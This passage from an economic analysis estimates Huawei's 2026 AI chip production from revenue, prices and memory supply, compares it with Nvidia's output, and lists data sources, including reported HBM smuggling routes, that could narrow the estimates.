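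It is therefore unclear whether Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026 or fell. Its dependence on foreign memory is just as uncertain. In Epoch AI's mix, 510,000 of the 750,000 chips with HBM, or 68 percent, use foreign stacks. That share drops to 27 percent if Huawei's memory use counts against the stockpile from the start of 2024 and there was no smuggling in either year. It rises to 100 percent if no Chinese HBM was ready in time.

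### What revenue and prices show

Revenue provides a check from outside the supply chain. In the spring, the Financial Times article *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million chips gives an average of $8,000 each, which looks too low because it is roughly the price of a 950PR, the cheapest of the three products.

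Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives September prices for all three chips, and start-of-year prices for those already on sale then. For the 950DT, the "earlier price" below is the lowest July quote implied by the reported 20 to 50 percent increase. The conversions use the story's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Chip | Units (Epoch AI) | Earlier price | Revenue at that price | September price | Revenue at that price |
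|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $8,900 | $6.7 billion | $11,900 | $8.9 billion |
| 910C | 430,000 | $13,400 | $5.8 billion | $16,400 | $7.0 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $24,800 | $7.9 billion | $37,300 | $11.9 billion |
| Total | 1.5 million | | $20.4 billion | | About $28 billion |

The chips in Epoch AI's mix should therefore bring in $20 billion to $28 billion, around twice the $12 billion Huawei expected. One explanation is that Huawei made fewer chips than estimated. With the same mix, $12 billion would equal sales of about 880,000 chips at the earlier prices or 650,000 at the September prices.

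But the forecast was also incomplete. The Financial Times reported that it was based on orders Huawei had already received, mostly for the 950PR, and could rise if production went better than planned. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. Without the 950DTs, the total at the earlier prices is $12.5 billion, close to the forecast. The 950PRs make up $6.7 billion of that, a little over half, which is consistent with most of the orders being for the 950PR. This supports 750,000 as the number customers ordered, but not as the number Huawei could make.

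Internal use alone could explain most of the gap. Huawei planned to keep about a third of its 910Cs in 2025. If it kept a third of all its AI chips in 2026, sales at the earlier prices would fall from $20.4 billion to $13.6 billion.

Huawei also may not book the revenue from a chip finished in December until the following year. At 108,000 950PRs a month, a one-month delay would move nearly $1 billion of revenue into 2027. Large customers also get discounts, and if the quoted prices include China's 13 percent value-added tax, Huawei's recorded revenue is about 12 percent lower than those prices imply. Given these uncertainties, the forecast is compatible with both 900,000 chips and 1.5 million.

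The revenue check works better for 2025. If Huawei had sold only 910Cs, at their early 2026 price of $13,400, it would have needed to sell about 560,000 to earn $7.5 billion. The total would be higher if Huawei also sold cheaper 910Bs or kept some chips for itself. If it had made only 200,000 Ascends that year, the maximum capacity Kessler gave, each would have had to sell for $37,500. So 200,000 can't be the count of all Ascends unless much of the revenue came from servers and networking equipment.

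Rising prices are much weaker evidence of volume. The 950DT's price had risen by 60 percent by September, according to The Straits Times, while Reuters reports a rise of 20 to 50 percent in two months. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported at the end of August that no 910Cs were left to buy. Like Huawei's own admission of a shortage, these reports show that customers wanted more chips than Huawei could deliver at the old prices. A company with orders for twice its output can sell out whether it makes 300,000 chips or 1.5 million.

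Higher prices may also reflect the rising cost of memory. That explanation is weaker for the 910C, because Huawei bought most of its memory before the end of 2024 and the chip's price still rose by more than a fifth. Strong demand probably accounts for more of that rise. Reuters also reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance, reaching 100,000 chips a year, partly by diverting chips meant for its own use. Sales can therefore rise during a shortage without an increase in production.

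### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI says that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6 percent.

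That range depends on how much uncertainty Epoch AI assigned to each input, so the cases above are a useful test of it. Memory bandwidth is a useful second measure. Epoch AI's published bandwidth share for 2026, 1.4 percent, counts only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Together those chips move 960,000 terabytes a second, compared with 68 million for Nvidia's chips. The bandwidth column instead compares all of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's total.

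| Case for 2026 | Chips | Share of Nvidia's computing speed | Share of Nvidia's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined low case | 525,000 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Combined high case | 2.06 million | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 7 million CXMT stacks | 2.45 million | 5.9% | 11% |
| "A few million" 910Cs (read as 3 million) | 3 million | 10% | 14% |
| 910Cs with unlimited memory (Patel and colleagues) | 5 million | 17% | 23% |

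The 6 percent limit holds up well for computing speed. Huawei stays below it even with 7 million CXMT stacks, and passes it only in the last two rows, which leave out the memory shortage. The limit does not hold for bandwidth, where Epoch AI's own mix comes close to 6 percent and the combined high case exceeds it. Huawei is still far behind, but a single figure of "less than 4 percent" understates how useful its chips are for work limited by bandwidth.

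Comparing the chips in 4-bit arithmetic doesn't help Huawei, because Nvidia's newer chips support it too. The B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and the 950 performs 2 quadrillion. Even if every Nvidia chip in 2026 were a B300 rather than a faster Rubin, Huawei's share would be about 3 percent.

Nvidia's output is also better known than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's disclosed revenue, and Nvidia has directly reported total sales for two recent chip generations. A 20 percent error in the estimate of Nvidia's output would still leave Huawei's share between 3.2 and 4.8 percent.

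If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's chips would provide nearly 200 times as much total computing speed as Huawei's. Epoch AI attributes this gap to two factors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the first factor to shrink to 11 and the second to grow to 9 by 2028, leaving a gap of about 100-fold. More memory would therefore help Huawei less each year unless its chips also got faster. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

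### Which data would narrow the estimates

A count of 950PRs would reduce the uncertainty most. If Huawei numbers the cards consecutively, a sample of serial numbers would be enough for a rough estimate. Allied statisticians used this method to estimate German tank production in the Second World War:

total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ cards in the sample) − 1

If the highest serial number among 20 randomly chosen cards were 500,000, the estimate would be about 525,000 cards produced. Huawei could defeat this method by skipping numbers or starting a new series for each customer. Buyers' records would be an alternative, since companies like Alibaba and Tencent know how many cards they received, but their published accounts give total capital spending, not chip counts.

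Teardowns of 910Cs from each quarter of 2026, sorted by production date, would be the most useful evidence about the foreign stockpiles. They would show when SMIC's dies replaced TSMC's and whether Huawei was still using Samsung's older memory. The samples would have to be fairly large. Thirty chips chosen at random would give the share with SMIC dies to within about 18 percentage points, and a hundred to within 10. For the newer chips, even one teardown would help. Opening a 950DT could identify the maker of its HBM, and opening a 950PR could show whether its memory is a form of HBM.

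Company filings would help most with estimates of Chinese HBM and packaging. For American chips, Epoch AI converts output into demand for wafers, packaging and memory, and compares that demand with what suppliers could provide. It assigns each component to the quarter in which a factory probably used it, which avoids some of the timing errors in sales figures. An analyst could do the same for Huawei if CXMT reported its HBM revenue separately and SJ Semiconductor reported how many AI packages it started and how many of them worked.

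Smuggled memory is harder to trace because much of it may not appear in trade records as memory. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) describes one route that The Information uncovered. A chip design firm makes processors too weak for data centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory stacks to them, and the finished packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors. Couriers then carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder to remove the memory and discard the processors.

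Chinese import statistics would not include packages carried in luggage. Export records from the places where the packaging companies operate might be more useful, since an unknown design firm shipping very expensive processors to Hong Kong would stand out. Those records would put an upper limit on the memory that reached China by this route, but would not show how many stacks survived removal.

Monthly memory prices would also help convert the suspected distributors' unusual revenue into a number of chips. A record of what those distributors charged would remove most of the uncertainty in that conversion, but it would not show sales through other companies.
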